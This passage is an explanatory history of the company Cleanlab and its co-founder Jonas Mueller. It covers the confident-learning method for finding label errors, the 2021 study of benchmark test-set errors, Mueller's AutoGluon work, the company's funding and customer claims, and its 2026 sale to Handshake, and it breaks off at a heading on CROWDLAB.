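# Jonas Mueller and the founding of Cleanlab

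## What problem was Cleanlab founded to solve?

Curtis Northcutt, Jonas Mueller and Anish Athalye founded Cleanlab, a San Francisco software company, in 2021. It sold tools for finding mistakes in the datasets behind artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and later tools for scoring how trustworthy a language model's answers are. The careers network Handshake bought the company in January 2026.

The mistakes were mostly wrong labels. A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, such as "dog" for a photograph or "negative" for a film review. Developers train a model on one collection of labelled examples, the training set, and measure its accuracy on examples they have held back, the test set. Often no expert has looked closely at either. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes where the labels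 in ten well-known datasets came from. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the makers took pictures from search engines and paid online workers to say whether each one showed the right object. In the IMDB set of film reviews, a review is labelled "negative" if its score is 4 or less out of 10, regardless of its text. QuickDraw consists of doodles, each labelled with the word that an online game told the player to draw, however the drawing turned out.

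In *Cleanlab*, his history of the company, Northcutt traces his interest to a failed attempt to train a model to recognise cheats. Between 2013 and 2016, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he built the system that detected cheating in MIT and Harvard's online courses. Tens of thousands of course certificates were label errors because students had earned them by cheating, which made the labels too unreliable to train the model.

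A model that trains on wrong labels learns some wrong answers. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They switched 40% of the training labels to wrong classes and trained a standard image model, which classified 60.2% of the unaltered test set correctly. When they removed the labels that their method identified as suspect and trained on the rest, accuracy rose to 86.7%. When 70% of the labels were wrong, cleaning raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 32.4%. On ImageNet's training set, where the errors were natural rather than planted, removing the suspect labels improved accuracy only moderately.

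Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's measured accuracy. If a cat is mislabelled "dog", a model that answers "cat" is marked wrong, and one that repeats the labeller's mistake is marked right. The accuracy figure alone does not reveal these scoring errors.

### How confident learning works

Confident learning is Northcutt's method for estimating which labels are wrong, and the open-source package cleanlab implements it. The method needs only the existing labels and predicted probabilities for each example, which can come from any model that outputs them. It doesn't require a set of labels known to be correct.

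The probabilities for each example must come from a model that was not trained on it, since a model can memorise a wrong label and predict it with high confidence. Northcutt and his co-authors split the data into four parts, trained a model on three, and collected its predictions for the fourth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once.

Take an invented dataset of ten pictures, with two classes, for which such a model has produced these figures:

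| Label in the dataset | Model's probability for that label, picture by picture | Average (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 |
| cat | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.80 |

The last column holds the thresholds. The threshold for each class *j* is the average probability that the model assigns to *j* across the examples labelled *j*.

The method then counts the examples in each class. An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only towards the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, it isn't counted. With two classes the probabilities add up to one, so the last "dog", with a dog probability of 0.1, has a cat probability of 0.9. This is above the cat threshold of 0.80, so the method counts the picture as a cat with a "dog" label. The other four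 dogs count as dogs, and three of the cats count as cats. The other two cats have a cat probability of 0.7, below the cat threshold, and a dog probability of 0.3, below the dog threshold of 0.70, so the method leaves them out.

The method turns the counts into an error rate by scaling them so that each label's total matches the number of examples with that label. The "dog" counts, four right and one wrong, already add up to five. The method scales the count of three cats up to five. The estimate is therefore one wrong label in ten pictures, or 10%.

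To choose which picture to flag, the method ranks the examples by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The last "dog" has the lowest margin, 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, followed by the two doubtful cats at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Since the estimate was one error, the method flags only the last "dog" and proposes "cat" instead. The 2019 paper tested several ways of choosing which examples to flag, and the 2021 study used this one.

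A simpler rule would flag every example whose most probable class differs from its label. It gives the same result on these ten pictures, but it wrongly flags examples when a model is overconfident about one class. For example, it would flag a sixth "dog" with a cat probability of 0.6. Confident learning would not count that picture as a cat, because 0.6 is low compared with the cat probabilities this model gives to pictures labelled "cat". In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% wrong labels, accuracy after cleaning was 83.9% with the simple rule and 86.7% with thresholds. The threshold method found 91% of the planted errors, and 78% of its flags were correct.

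### The 2021 study of test sets

Researchers already knew that ImageNet's training labels contained errors. In the test-set study, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to look for label errors in the data used to evaluate models, covering six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. Where a dataset had no separate test set, they examined all of it. They then hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review the flagged examples, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Five workers reviewed each example.

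| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (pictures) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
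| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated average error rate was at least 3.3%. Both averages give each dataset equal weight, but the results varied widely between datasets. The workers confirmed only 15% of the flags on MNIST, compared with about 90% on AudioSet, and half of the datasets had estimated error rates below 2%.

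The standard for a "confirmed" error was also fairly loose. A flagged label counted as one if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. Of ImageNet's 2,916 confirmed errors, fewer than half (1,428) were plain mistakes with an agreed correction, meaning that a majority of workers preferred the proposed replacement. A majority thought both labels applied in 597 cases and neither in 293, and there was no majority in the other 598.

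The count is also too low because the workers never saw unflagged examples. Expert reviewers therefore examined 1,934 ImageNet pictures, both flagged and unflagged, spending an average of 67 seconds per label, compared with five for the online workers. They found something wrong with 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since nearly nine in ten ImageNet pictures were unflagged, the paper estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. By that estimate, confident learning missed most of the errors, though more than half of those it missed were pictures to which two labels applied. The method seems best understood as a way to decide what people should check first, since a flagged picture was 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as an unflagged one.

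"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting or removing the bad labels left their ranking largely unchanged. On the 1,428 correctable examples alone, however, the ranking changed greatly. NASNet-large fell from first against the original labels to 29th against the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The paper attributes this to larger models having learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

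They then simulated noisier test sets by randomly discarding correctly labelled pictures. Correctable errors made up 2.9% of the test set at the start. Once they made up about 9% of the remaining pictures, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on accuracy measured against the corrected labels. This suggests that a company with messier data than ImageNet's could choose the wrong model by trusting its test scores.

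The result is best treated as suggestive. In the full results, a version of ResNet-50 from the software library PyTorch ranks second on the corrected labels, while a version of the same design from another library, Keras, ranks 28th, so model size cannot fully explain the rankings. The proposed corrections also came from a ResNet-50's predictions, which may have favoured similar models. A parallel test on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result but relied on just 18 corrected pictures.

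### Where the method goes wrong

Confident learning depends on the accuracy of the model's predicted probabilities. The method misses a label error if the model gives the example's true class a probability below the threshold, and it can flag a correct label if the model gives some other class a probability above that class's threshold. In the test-set study, this happened with unusual views of ordinary objects, such as a photograph cropped to one part of an old sewing machine and an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit. In the 2019 experiments, a simple text model had trouble with sarcastic product reviews.

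Human checking does not remove every such case. One ImageNet picture was labeled "tick", and the model predicted "scorpion". The workers accepted the model's label, but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion.

A deeper limit is that the method assumes the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. Northcutt took the idea partly from quantum computing, where a "noisy channel" flips bits at certain rates; here it flips labels. The assumption allows for a leopard being more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but not for a blurred photo of a leopard being more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one, which is surely common. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counting step can find label errors exactly even when the model's probabilities are somewhat off, but the proof depends on this assumption. It also requires each label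 to be more likely on examples of its own class than on those of any other, and the errors in the probabilities to stay within set bounds.

Outside evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's flags on CIFAR-10 with human judgements of the same pictures and found that the two did not match well. The paper advised caution in using the flags as a substitute for human labels.

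### Errors in language-model benchmarks

Tests for language models usually consist of questions with an answer key, and a wrong answer in the key is a kind of label error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues re-checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. In one arithmetic problem, there were 14 bags of cookies and the question was how many bags there were, but the answer in the key was 2. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad questions or keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The bad labels had also hidden some real failures on easy questions.

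Harder tests have been no more accurate. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. All scores rose, while the order of the models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That matches the 2021 finding on ImageNet, but corrections do not always leave the order similar. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place on GSM8K after the faulty questions were revised.

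Methods for finding suspected label errors have also changed. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, although another language model, GPT-5.4, made most of those judgments. They also found that mistakes from GSM8K reappeared in newer benchmarks whose makers had reused its questions without checking the answers.

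## How did the three founders come together, and what did Mueller bring?

Northcutt, Mueller and Athalye all came to MIT in 2013, Northcutt and Mueller as doctoral students and Athalye as an undergraduate. Most of what is public about how they came to start a company comes from Northcutt's posts and interviews after the founding. Mueller gave a much shorter account to Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter. The two accounts mostly agree, though some details are hard to reconcile.

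### From cheating students to a software package

Northcutt told the Datacast podcast in August 2022 that he wanted to write his doctorate on education and AI, which led him to Isaac Chuang, an MIT professor of physics and computer science who worked on quantum computers and online education. Northcutt studied data from MIT and Harvard's online courses and found that some students had opened two accounts. They gave a wrong answer on the first account, clicked "show the answer", and pasted the correct answer into the second account to earn the certificate. Northcutt wrote an algorithm to detect this pattern, then turned from cheating to the general problem of wrong labels.

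An early result was Rank Pruning, a method for training models on two-class datasets with wrong labels, which Northcutt, Wu and Chuang presented in *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017). It already used the class thresholds and counts of confident learning. The method estimates the share of true positives labeled "negative" by calculating the share of "negative" labels among the examples that clear the positive threshold. It then removes the estimated number of errors, lowest-ranked examples first, and trains on the rest. In one test, the model distinguished handwritten ones from other digits when half of the ones had the wrong label and half of the "one" labels were false. It misclassified 0.25% of digits.

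Northcutt recalls that people doubted the theory could work when he presented it at a conference, and that he released the code to convince them. He dates this first version of cleanlab to 2017. Cerebral Valley instead described cleanlab as an open-source project that Mueller "and his co-founders" pioneered at MIT in 2018.

The code that accompanied the 2017 paper was called "rankpruning". The earliest version of cleanlab in the piwheels catalogue of Python packages is 0.0.2, from 22 November 2018, and the main tool in that month's package was still called RankPruning. So 2017 seems to be the date of the predecessor, and 2018 the date of the package under its present name.

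Crediting all three founders is harder to support. The package's November 2018 page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, linked to Northcutt's personal account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Mueller finished his doctorate that year and went to Amazon. He told Cerebral Valley that "we" published papers and released the code, but he may have been speaking for the company.

### How three friends became a company

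In *Letter from the CEO*, a 2023 post announcing the company's first funding, Northcutt wrote that Mueller was "the first person" he told about his discovery, in 2016. Mueller remembers Northcutt "chatting with us" about how to detect incorrect labels automatically, but doesn't say when this happened or who heard first, so the 2016 date comes from Northcutt's memory seven years later.

In the same letter, Northcutt wrote that he turned to Athalye when it was time to extend the work to all datasets, because Athalye was the smartest person in computer systems he knew at MIT. This puts Mueller before Athalye, but in the Datacast interview Athalye comes first. In that account, Northcutt and Athalye met up in Sweden in 2018 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, where Athalye had just won a best-paper award for exposing flaws in defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered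 to fool a model. Northcutt told him about errors in MNIST and ImageNet, and they worked together for about two years on what became the test-set study. Northcutt "eventually" invited Mueller.

The two versions can both be true if Mueller heard about the idea in 2016 and joined the research around 2020. Northcutt told Datacast that Mueller helped the other two think about what label errors mean outside curated benchmarks and was invaluable in finishing the paper. Athalye built the website that displays the errors, with suggestions from the others.

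Northcutt had meanwhile co-founded another start-up, ChipBrain, in 2020. ChipBrain used cleanlab to improve the labels in a large dataset of emotions and trained a model to detect emotions. The company did not work out, which he attributed to health issues and other factors, and he regretted founding it with people he had not known for long. He also came to believe that his research on cleanlab was worth tens of millions of dollars. For the next company, he chose friends from MIT. He told Datacast that he had known them for over a decade, a slight exaggeration since they had all arrived in 2013.

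Mueller gives a more commercial reason for the timing. He says companies including Google and Amazon had begun to use the free library and were asking for support, so the three decided "at the end of 2021" to build a company around it. Athalye's entry in The Org, a directory of company staff, lists him as chief technology officer from October 2021. In April 2022, Northcutt described the company as "a few months old" on paper.

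It is less clear when Mueller began working at Cleanlab full time. An early version of the test-set study lists Northcutt with ChipBrain and MIT, Athalye with MIT, and Mueller with Amazon. The November 2021 version adds Cleanlab for Northcutt and Athalye but lists Mueller only with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He may still have had a role at Cleanlab then, since researchers often list the employer they had when they did the work. But The Org's *Jonas Mueller* also lists him at AWS until 2022, and Cleanlab's *The Team* lists four years at AWS, which fits a start there in 2018.

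Northcutt was calling Mueller chief scientist by April 2022, and by August he was telling Datacast that Mueller had left Amazon. It seems most likely that Mueller started full time in the first half of 2022. The month is unknown, as is whether he worked for the company part time before that.

The three founders were friends from their student years, but Mueller had left MIT about three years before Cleanlab started, so the common description of them as MIT colleagues is only loosely true. According to MIT News, Northcutt received his doctorate in 2021 and Athalye in 2023, so Athalye was still a student when he became chief technology officer. Their fields also differed. Northcutt studied machine learning in a quantum-computing lab, and Athalye's doctorate was in computer systems.

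### What Mueller brought

Northcutt's letter describes what each founder contributed: his own research improved datasets automatically, Mueller's improved models automatically, and Athalye knew how to build secure systems that could handle heavy use. Athalye's open-source projects had collected more than 30,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. He had also interned at Google, Dropbox and OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, one of Cleanlab's investors, described this experience as having "built ML systems at OpenAI and Google" in its 2023 post *Hardening the Data Moat*.

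Mueller came to machine learning from statistics. He studied applied mathematics and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote his honours thesis on the genetics of fruit flies. His page on an MIT website, *Jonas Mueller*, lists his 2018 doctoral thesis as "Flexible models for understanding and optimizing complex populations". His papers up to 2020 range from comparing the meaning of sentences to the development of the pancreas. None of those he lists has label errors in its title, but one from 2020 is on a closely related problem, improving a group of models' estimates of their own uncertainty.

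At AWS, Mueller worked on AutoML, software that automatically chooses, trains and combines machine-learning models. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free tool that does this for data in tables, such as spreadsheets. The user names a file and the column to predict, and one command builds the model.

The software first determines the task from the column's contents, sorting the rows into classes if the column contains words and predicting a number if it contains numbers with few repeats. It converts text and dates into numerical form and treats a missing category as its own category, because the absence of a value can be informative. Then it trains a fixed list of models, including neural networks and several kinds based on decision trees.

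Earlier AutoML tools mostly searched for the best single model and its settings. AutoGluon focuses more on combining models. It feeds the first layer's predictions, along with the original data, into a second layer of models, and can add further layers. The final prediction is a weighted combination of the last layer's predictions.

The second layer must learn from predictions on examples that the first layer did not train on, because a model's predictions on its own training examples look too good. AutoGluon therefore holds out each part of the data in turn, as Northcutt and his co-authors did for confident learning, so that every row gets a prediction from a copy of each model that did not train on that row. If time allows, the software repeats this with new random splits and averages the results to make the predictions steadier.

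AutoGluon's developers wanted these held-out predictions to improve accuracy, but confident learning also needs them as input. For the test-set study, Northcutt and colleagues had to produce them largely by hand, by trying common models on each dataset and keeping the most accurate. Users of the early cleanlab package also had to supply a model or accept the default, a simple model called logistic regression.

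That was a serious obstacle for a company hoping to sell to people who had never trained a model. Automatic training removes it, and a stronger model should also give better flags, since confident learning depends on the quality of the probabilities it receives. But a model can choose the right class most of the time and still assign misleading probabilities. Northcutt promised in his letter that Cleanlab Studio, the company's paid product, would train the models itself with "state-of-the-art auto-ML", though he did not say whether this was AutoGluon.

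The evidence for AutoGluon was strong but came from its own developers. They tested it against five other AutoML systems, including Google's, on 50 prediction tasks and found it faster and much more accurate. In two popular contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, it beat 99% of the human entrants after four hours of training.

Later accounts tend to give Mueller too much of the credit for AutoGluon. Menlo Ventures wrote that Mueller "created" it, and Northcutt wrote that Mueller "built" Amazon's AutoML layer. The paper lists seven authors, with Nick Erickson and Mueller first and marked as equal contributors, and it covers only the part of AutoGluon that handles tables. In a newer version of *Jonas Mueller*, Mueller says he "co-developed" the software, which matches the paper better.

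Mueller also brought experience of how bad data limits AutoML. He told Cerebral Valley that AutoML had let software engineers without special training do well on benchmark and tutorial datasets, but that they got little value from it at their own companies because the data was full of problems they could not diagnose. He concluded that AutoML would need "something that tells you everything wrong with your data". Northcutt had started with the problem of bad labels and needed good models to find them, so Mueller's work on models complemented his.

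### Who wrote the research

Mueller's part in the underlying research is easier to establish than the dates, because the papers name their authors.

| Work | Authors | Mueller's part |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Pruning (2017) | Northcutt, Wu, Chuang | Not an author |
| Confident learning (2019) | Northcutt, Jiang, Chuang | Thanked for help with notation |
| AutoGluon-Tabular (2020) | Erickson, Mueller and five others | Equal first author |
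| Test-set study (2021) | Northcutt, Athalye, Mueller | Third author |

Neither Mueller nor Athalye co-wrote "Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels", the paper that gave the company its central method. In the acknowledgements, Northcutt and his colleagues thank Mueller for helping with notation and Athalye for suggesting the first step of one part of a proof. These contributions are small, but they show that both men had seen the work in some detail before the company existed, which fits Northcutt's account.

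Even Northcutt's credit for confident learning needs some qualification. Cleanlab says in its founders' biographies that he "invented confident learning". He was the paper's first author and the method was the core of his doctorate, but the paper presents it as a generalisation of earlier work. By 2005, other researchers had pioneered counting likely errors in two-class problems, and in 2008 Elkan and Noto introduced thresholds for cases where the positive labels were known to be correct. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang extended these ideas to many classes with errors in any of them, and proved when the result would be exact.

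When Mueller recalled that the founders "published some ML papers together," he was probably referring to the test-set study and its earlier workshop version. The study is the only paper with Northcutt listed on Mueller's MIT page, though that list is incomplete.

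## How did a free tool become a business, and how was it funded and sold?

The free cleanlab package could find errors, but it was little use to companies that had no model of their own and no convenient way to fix those errors. Cleanlab built Cleanlab Studio for these companies, according to its first funding press release.

### What was free and what was paid

In July 2023, Mueller, Northcutt and Athalye explained the difference in *Most AI & Analytics are impaired by data issues*. A user of the free package trains a model and passes its outputs to cleanlab in about three lines of code. The package returns a list of suspected problems, including wrong labels, outliers (examples unlike the rest), near duplicates and drift (changes in the data over time). The user then decides what to do about them.

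Studio ran optimised versions of the same algorithms, so customers were mostly paying for what surrounded them.

| | cleanlab package | Cleanlab Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The user supplies it | Studio trains it |
| Finding problems | In Python code | In a web browser, or in code |
| Fixing problems | The user arranges it | On screen, one by one or in bulk |
| Putting a new model to use | Not included | A few clicks |
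| Price | Free, or a paid licence for firms that wanted to keep their code private | Free tier, or an enterprise subscription |

Cleanlab sold a paid licence because it had released the package under the AGPL, which lets anyone use and change code for free but requires people who distribute software containing it to publish that software's code on the same terms. If they modify the AGPL code, this requirement also covers services that others use over a network. Mueller and colleagues invited companies to contact the sales team if they wanted to run cleanlab in production but could not publish their code. They wrote that many of the biggest technology companies had bought commercial licences with support.

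Northcutt compared the free package to a doctor's diagnosis and Studio to the treatment or surgery. The evidence that Studio worked better came from two tests by Cleanlab itself, one on text and one on tables. The company trained the same model on the original data, on data without the flagged examples, and on data that Studio had corrected automatically. Mueller and colleagues report that removing the flagged examples helped and that correcting them helped much more. But the tests compared deleting with correcting, and a programmer could also use the free package's output to correct labels.

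Studio was available long before its official launch. In April 2022, Northcutt invited readers to sign up, and *cleanlab 2.0* (Northcutt, Mueller and Athalye, 2022), which announced a new version of the free package, also included an invitation. The official launch, in July 2023, was of Cleanlab Studio for Enterprise, a subscription version for large organisations.

### One dataset in Cleanlab Studio

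In *How To Train and Deploy Reliable Models on Messy Real-World Data*, Goh, Mueller and Athalye ran 5,000 Amazon reviews of magazines through the process. Each review had a "positive" or "negative" label based on its star rating. Some labels contradicted the text, presumably because customers had clicked on the wrong number of stars.

According to Cleanlab's guide for new users, the user starts by uploading a file to Studio, which detects the type of data in each column. The user then chooses the task and the columns that contain the labels and the text. A fast mode gives quicker but possibly worse results, while the regular mode can take up to 24 hours on a large dataset.

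Studio then trained its models. For text, it combined large language models with smaller ones that it trained further on the customer's data. For tables, it used a mix of models much like AutoGluon's.

The user then sees the suspect reviews, ranked by severity, each with a suggested new label. The guide recommends looking through them, but Goh and colleagues changed hundreds of labels with a button that automatically replaces those of the most suspect examples. They then had Studio train a new model on the corrected reviews and put it online to classify new reviews.

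They tested both models on 1,000 other reviews whose labels they had checked carefully. The first model classified 91.8% correctly and the second 94.1%, so mistakes fell from 82 to 59, or by 28%.

They also reported that Studio had beaten OpenAI's language models. The OpenAI model in the test, babbage, reached 92.5%, but they had trained it on the uncorrected reviews. Trained on those same reviews, Studio's own model did slightly worse than babbage, so the advantage came from the corrected labels, which would probably have helped babbage too.

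Automatic correction can replace good labels with bad ones, and this test did not measure that risk separately. In the founders' 2021 study, human reviewers confirmed about 73% of the flags they checked in a much larger set of Amazon reviews, so correcting every flag without checking would have introduced some errors. The most suspect examples should be safer to change than the rest.

### The two funding rounds

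Cleanlab announced its $5 million seed round together with Studio for Enterprise. Plushcap's *Cleanlab Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the announcement to 20 July 2023. Bain Capital Ventures led the round, and the smaller investors included AME Cloud Ventures (a Yahoo founder's fund) and Naveen Rao of the AI company MosaicML. Some of the money may have arrived well before then, since Northcutt wrote in April 2022 that the team had quadrupled in half a year.

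Aaref Hilaly, a partner at Bain, said in the press release that language models trained on messy data tend to reproduce its flaws, and that their performance still depended largely on data. He told VentureBeat that open source made the product easier to adopt, and Northcutt told VentureBeat that the free package had more than 10,000 users and the cloud product more than 100 customers. Studio had a free tier, so it is unclear how many of those customers paid.

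The Series A followed on 10 October 2023. Menlo Ventures and TQ Ventures led the $25 million round, and Bain invested again, according to Cleanlab's press release. This brought the total raised to $30 million. Matt Murphy of Menlo and Schuster Tanger of TQ joined the board. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Cleanlab, gives the same date and amounts.

Databricks Ventures was a new investor. Its parent company, the data-software firm Databricks, had announced a partnership with Cleanlab in June. The October press release also lists Databricks as a user, but its investment and partnership make its endorsement less independent than an ordinary customer's.

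Murphy said that most investors in generative AI were chasing the biggest model, and that better data could save billions and improve results. Menlo Ventures called Cleanlab "open-core", which usually means a free base with paid features on top. Menlo also wrote that Cleanlab's algorithms raise model accuracy by 10–30%, but didn't cite a test. In the magazine-review example, accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points.

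Cleanlab introduced the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) in its October announcement. TLM, at first a trial feature inside Studio, scores the trustworthiness of each language-model answer. Menlo presented it as a way to deal with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Tanger's statement was still about wrong labels. His reasons for investing included customers' results, such as a "percent reduction in labeled transactions", which almost certainly referred to the Spanish bank BBVA.

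### How well the customer claims hold up

Northcutt wrote in the July 2023 letter that BBVA had cut its labelling costs by more than 98%, and invited readers to imagine spending $20,000 instead of $1 million. But David Muelas Recuenco, the BBVA data scientist he quoted, was talking about the number of labelled transactions needed to train a model and didn't mention a cost.

Descriptions of the 98% saving varied. The press release for the seed round also applied it to the costs of preparing the dataset and training the model. In MIT Startup Exchange's video pitch *10.25.23-Digital-Cleanlab* (2023), a Cleanlab engineer said that the bank had reduced "labeling efforts" by 98%. Cleanlab's page for financial companies applied the figure only to the number of labelled transactions.

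That narrower claim matches the bank's own account, BBVA AI Factory's *Money talks*. BBVA was updating a model that sorts customers' transactions into categories such as payroll and leisure. The old model had used three million labelled transactions and the new one used about 40,000, nearly 99% fewer. BBVA gives no cost figures, and costs could have fallen by much less than 98% because automatic rules had produced some of the old labels, presumably at a much lower cost than human labelling.

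Cleanlab also does not seem to have caused most of the reduction. According to BBVA, the bank moved one million of the old transactions to a new set of categories, then used Annotify, its own tool for choosing the most useful examples to label, to pick 30,000 of them. The team then added recent transactions in several rounds. BBVA says cleanlab helped make the labels consistent by finding similar transactions that annotators had put in different categories.

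Cleanlab's quotations from Muelas Recuenco make this division less clear. The bank's article credits both Annotify and cleanlab in one sentence, then says in the next that "this process" made it possible to train the model. Northcutt's letter omits the part about Annotify, so "this process" appears to mean cleanlab alone. The press release goes further, quoting him as saying that Cleanlab "helped us improve accuracy by 28%", whereas in the letter Muelas Recuenco attributes the improvement to "the current model".

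The 28% figure is hard to interpret. In the text of its article, BBVA says that accuracy improved but gives no percentage, and the categories had changed between the two models, so their scores are not directly comparable. BBVA also says it used the free open-source library, although Cleanlab cited the result when it launched its paid product.

Patrick Violette, a Google engineer, called cleanlab one of his "go-to libraries" after a successful pilot project. Northcutt and colleagues published the quote in 2022 as praise for the free package. The company reused it in both of its 2023 funding announcements, with "pilot project" shortened to "project" in the second.

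Some of the use at large companies also began with Northcutt. In his history of the company, he writes that he applied cleanlab's algorithms at Amazon in 2017 and added the package to Google's code in 2019, while interning at each. He later described these internships as trial runs for enterprise customers. Violette's comment shows that other people at Google used the package, but Google's name on a customer list is little evidence that it paid for anything.

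The broadest claims are about the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies. In October 2023, Cleanlab said that more than 10% of them, or over 50 companies, used its software. By January 2026, Northcutt was claiming in a letter that it was used by "100+ of Fortune-100 companies", which is impossible. He probably meant "over 100 of Fortune-500 organizations", the figure in the company description below the letter. The letter's claim is about the open-source package, so it could include companies where a few employees had used it for free.

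### From datasets to AI agents

Over the next two years, the company moved from checking the data that goes into models to checking the answers they produce. Most of its 2023 posts in Plushcap's index are about finding errors in datasets. From October 2024, nearly all are about language models' answers, and in September 2025 the company published five posts about AI agents on a single day. An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as handling a customer's complaint.

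Cleanlab later added a note to its 2022 post on the free package, describing data quality as its "earlier work" and the company as "the control layer for AI agents". By "control layer" it meant software that detects an agent's bad answers as they are produced and corrects them automatically. A feature introduced in November 2025 let non-engineering staff correct an agent's behaviour in ordinary language.

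A likely reason for the change is that many companies had begun to use ready-made language models, which didn't require them to collect and label training data. These companies had less data for Studio to clean, but they still needed to know when a model's answer was wrong.

The free package is still much more visible than the later products. It has about 11,600 stars on GitHub, compared with 24 for the code that connects other software to TLM. Star counts are only weak evidence about sales, since paying customers have little reason to star such code.

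### The sale to Handshake

Northcutt announced on 28 January 2026 that Handshake had bought Cleanlab. Handshake began as a job platform for students. *The Expert Network Behind Handshake AI's Model Training* (2025), by the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins, describes how by July 2025 Handshake was also supplying experts to help leading AI laboratories train their models.

Northcutt explained the sale by saying that the two companies complemented each other. During the sale talks, he learned that other suppliers of training data were recruiting their experts through Handshake's network of 20 million people. Handshake had started selling to the laboratories directly and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within seven months. But he thought it lacked a research team to work with the laboratories, and Cleanlab could provide one.

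The sale ended Cleanlab's focus on selling software to ordinary businesses. Northcutt wrote that the team's "singular focus" would be research at Handshake on high-quality data for the most advanced models. He told enterprise customers that reliability was still their biggest problem with AI and that Cleanlab would now address it "upstream" by improving the data behind the models they used. He did not promise to keep Studio or TLM running.

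MergerLinks (2026), a database of company sales, lists the financial terms as undisclosed. Without a price, there is no way to tell whether the investors made a profit on their $30 million.

Handshake's AI business has since grown quickly. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, put the business's revenue at about $1 billion, according to a September report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). Handshake pays 60–70% of that to the experts, which leaves roughly $300 million. The experts recreate real work tasks, including the files and software involved, and write criteria for grading a model's attempts. Handshake is also developing automatic graders, which is similar to Cleanlab's work on checking answers. But the business was already growing fast before the purchase, so we can't tell from its revenue how much Cleanlab's team contributed.

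Northcutt wrote that the free package would stay open source after the sale, under the Apache-2.0 licence. This licence lets companies build the package into their products without publishing their own code, so they no longer need the commercial licence that Cleanlab used to sell. Giving up that income made sense because the team was now working on Handshake's training data.

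## What did Mueller do as chief scientist?

Northcutt's group had already published confident learning when Cleanlab began. As chief scientist, Mueller worked on problems that it didn't cover. On an earlier version of his MIT page, he listed four workshop papers from 2022 about finding problems in data, each with a link to its code. He wrote two of them with Kuan, one on scoring how likely each label is to be right and the other on detecting examples unlike a model's training data. He and Wang wrote a third on finding label errors in text where every word has its own label, such as "person" or "place". The fourth paper introduced CROWDLAB, a method for data that several people have labelled.

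Mueller's name comes last on all four papers, where the senior researcher is usually listed in machine learning. His page also advertised for interns and engineers, so he seems to have spent part of his time recruiting and supervising. It lists other papers from 2022 and 2023 on subjects such as reinforcement learning, but work on these probably began while he was at Amazon.

### CROWDLAB: when annotators disagree

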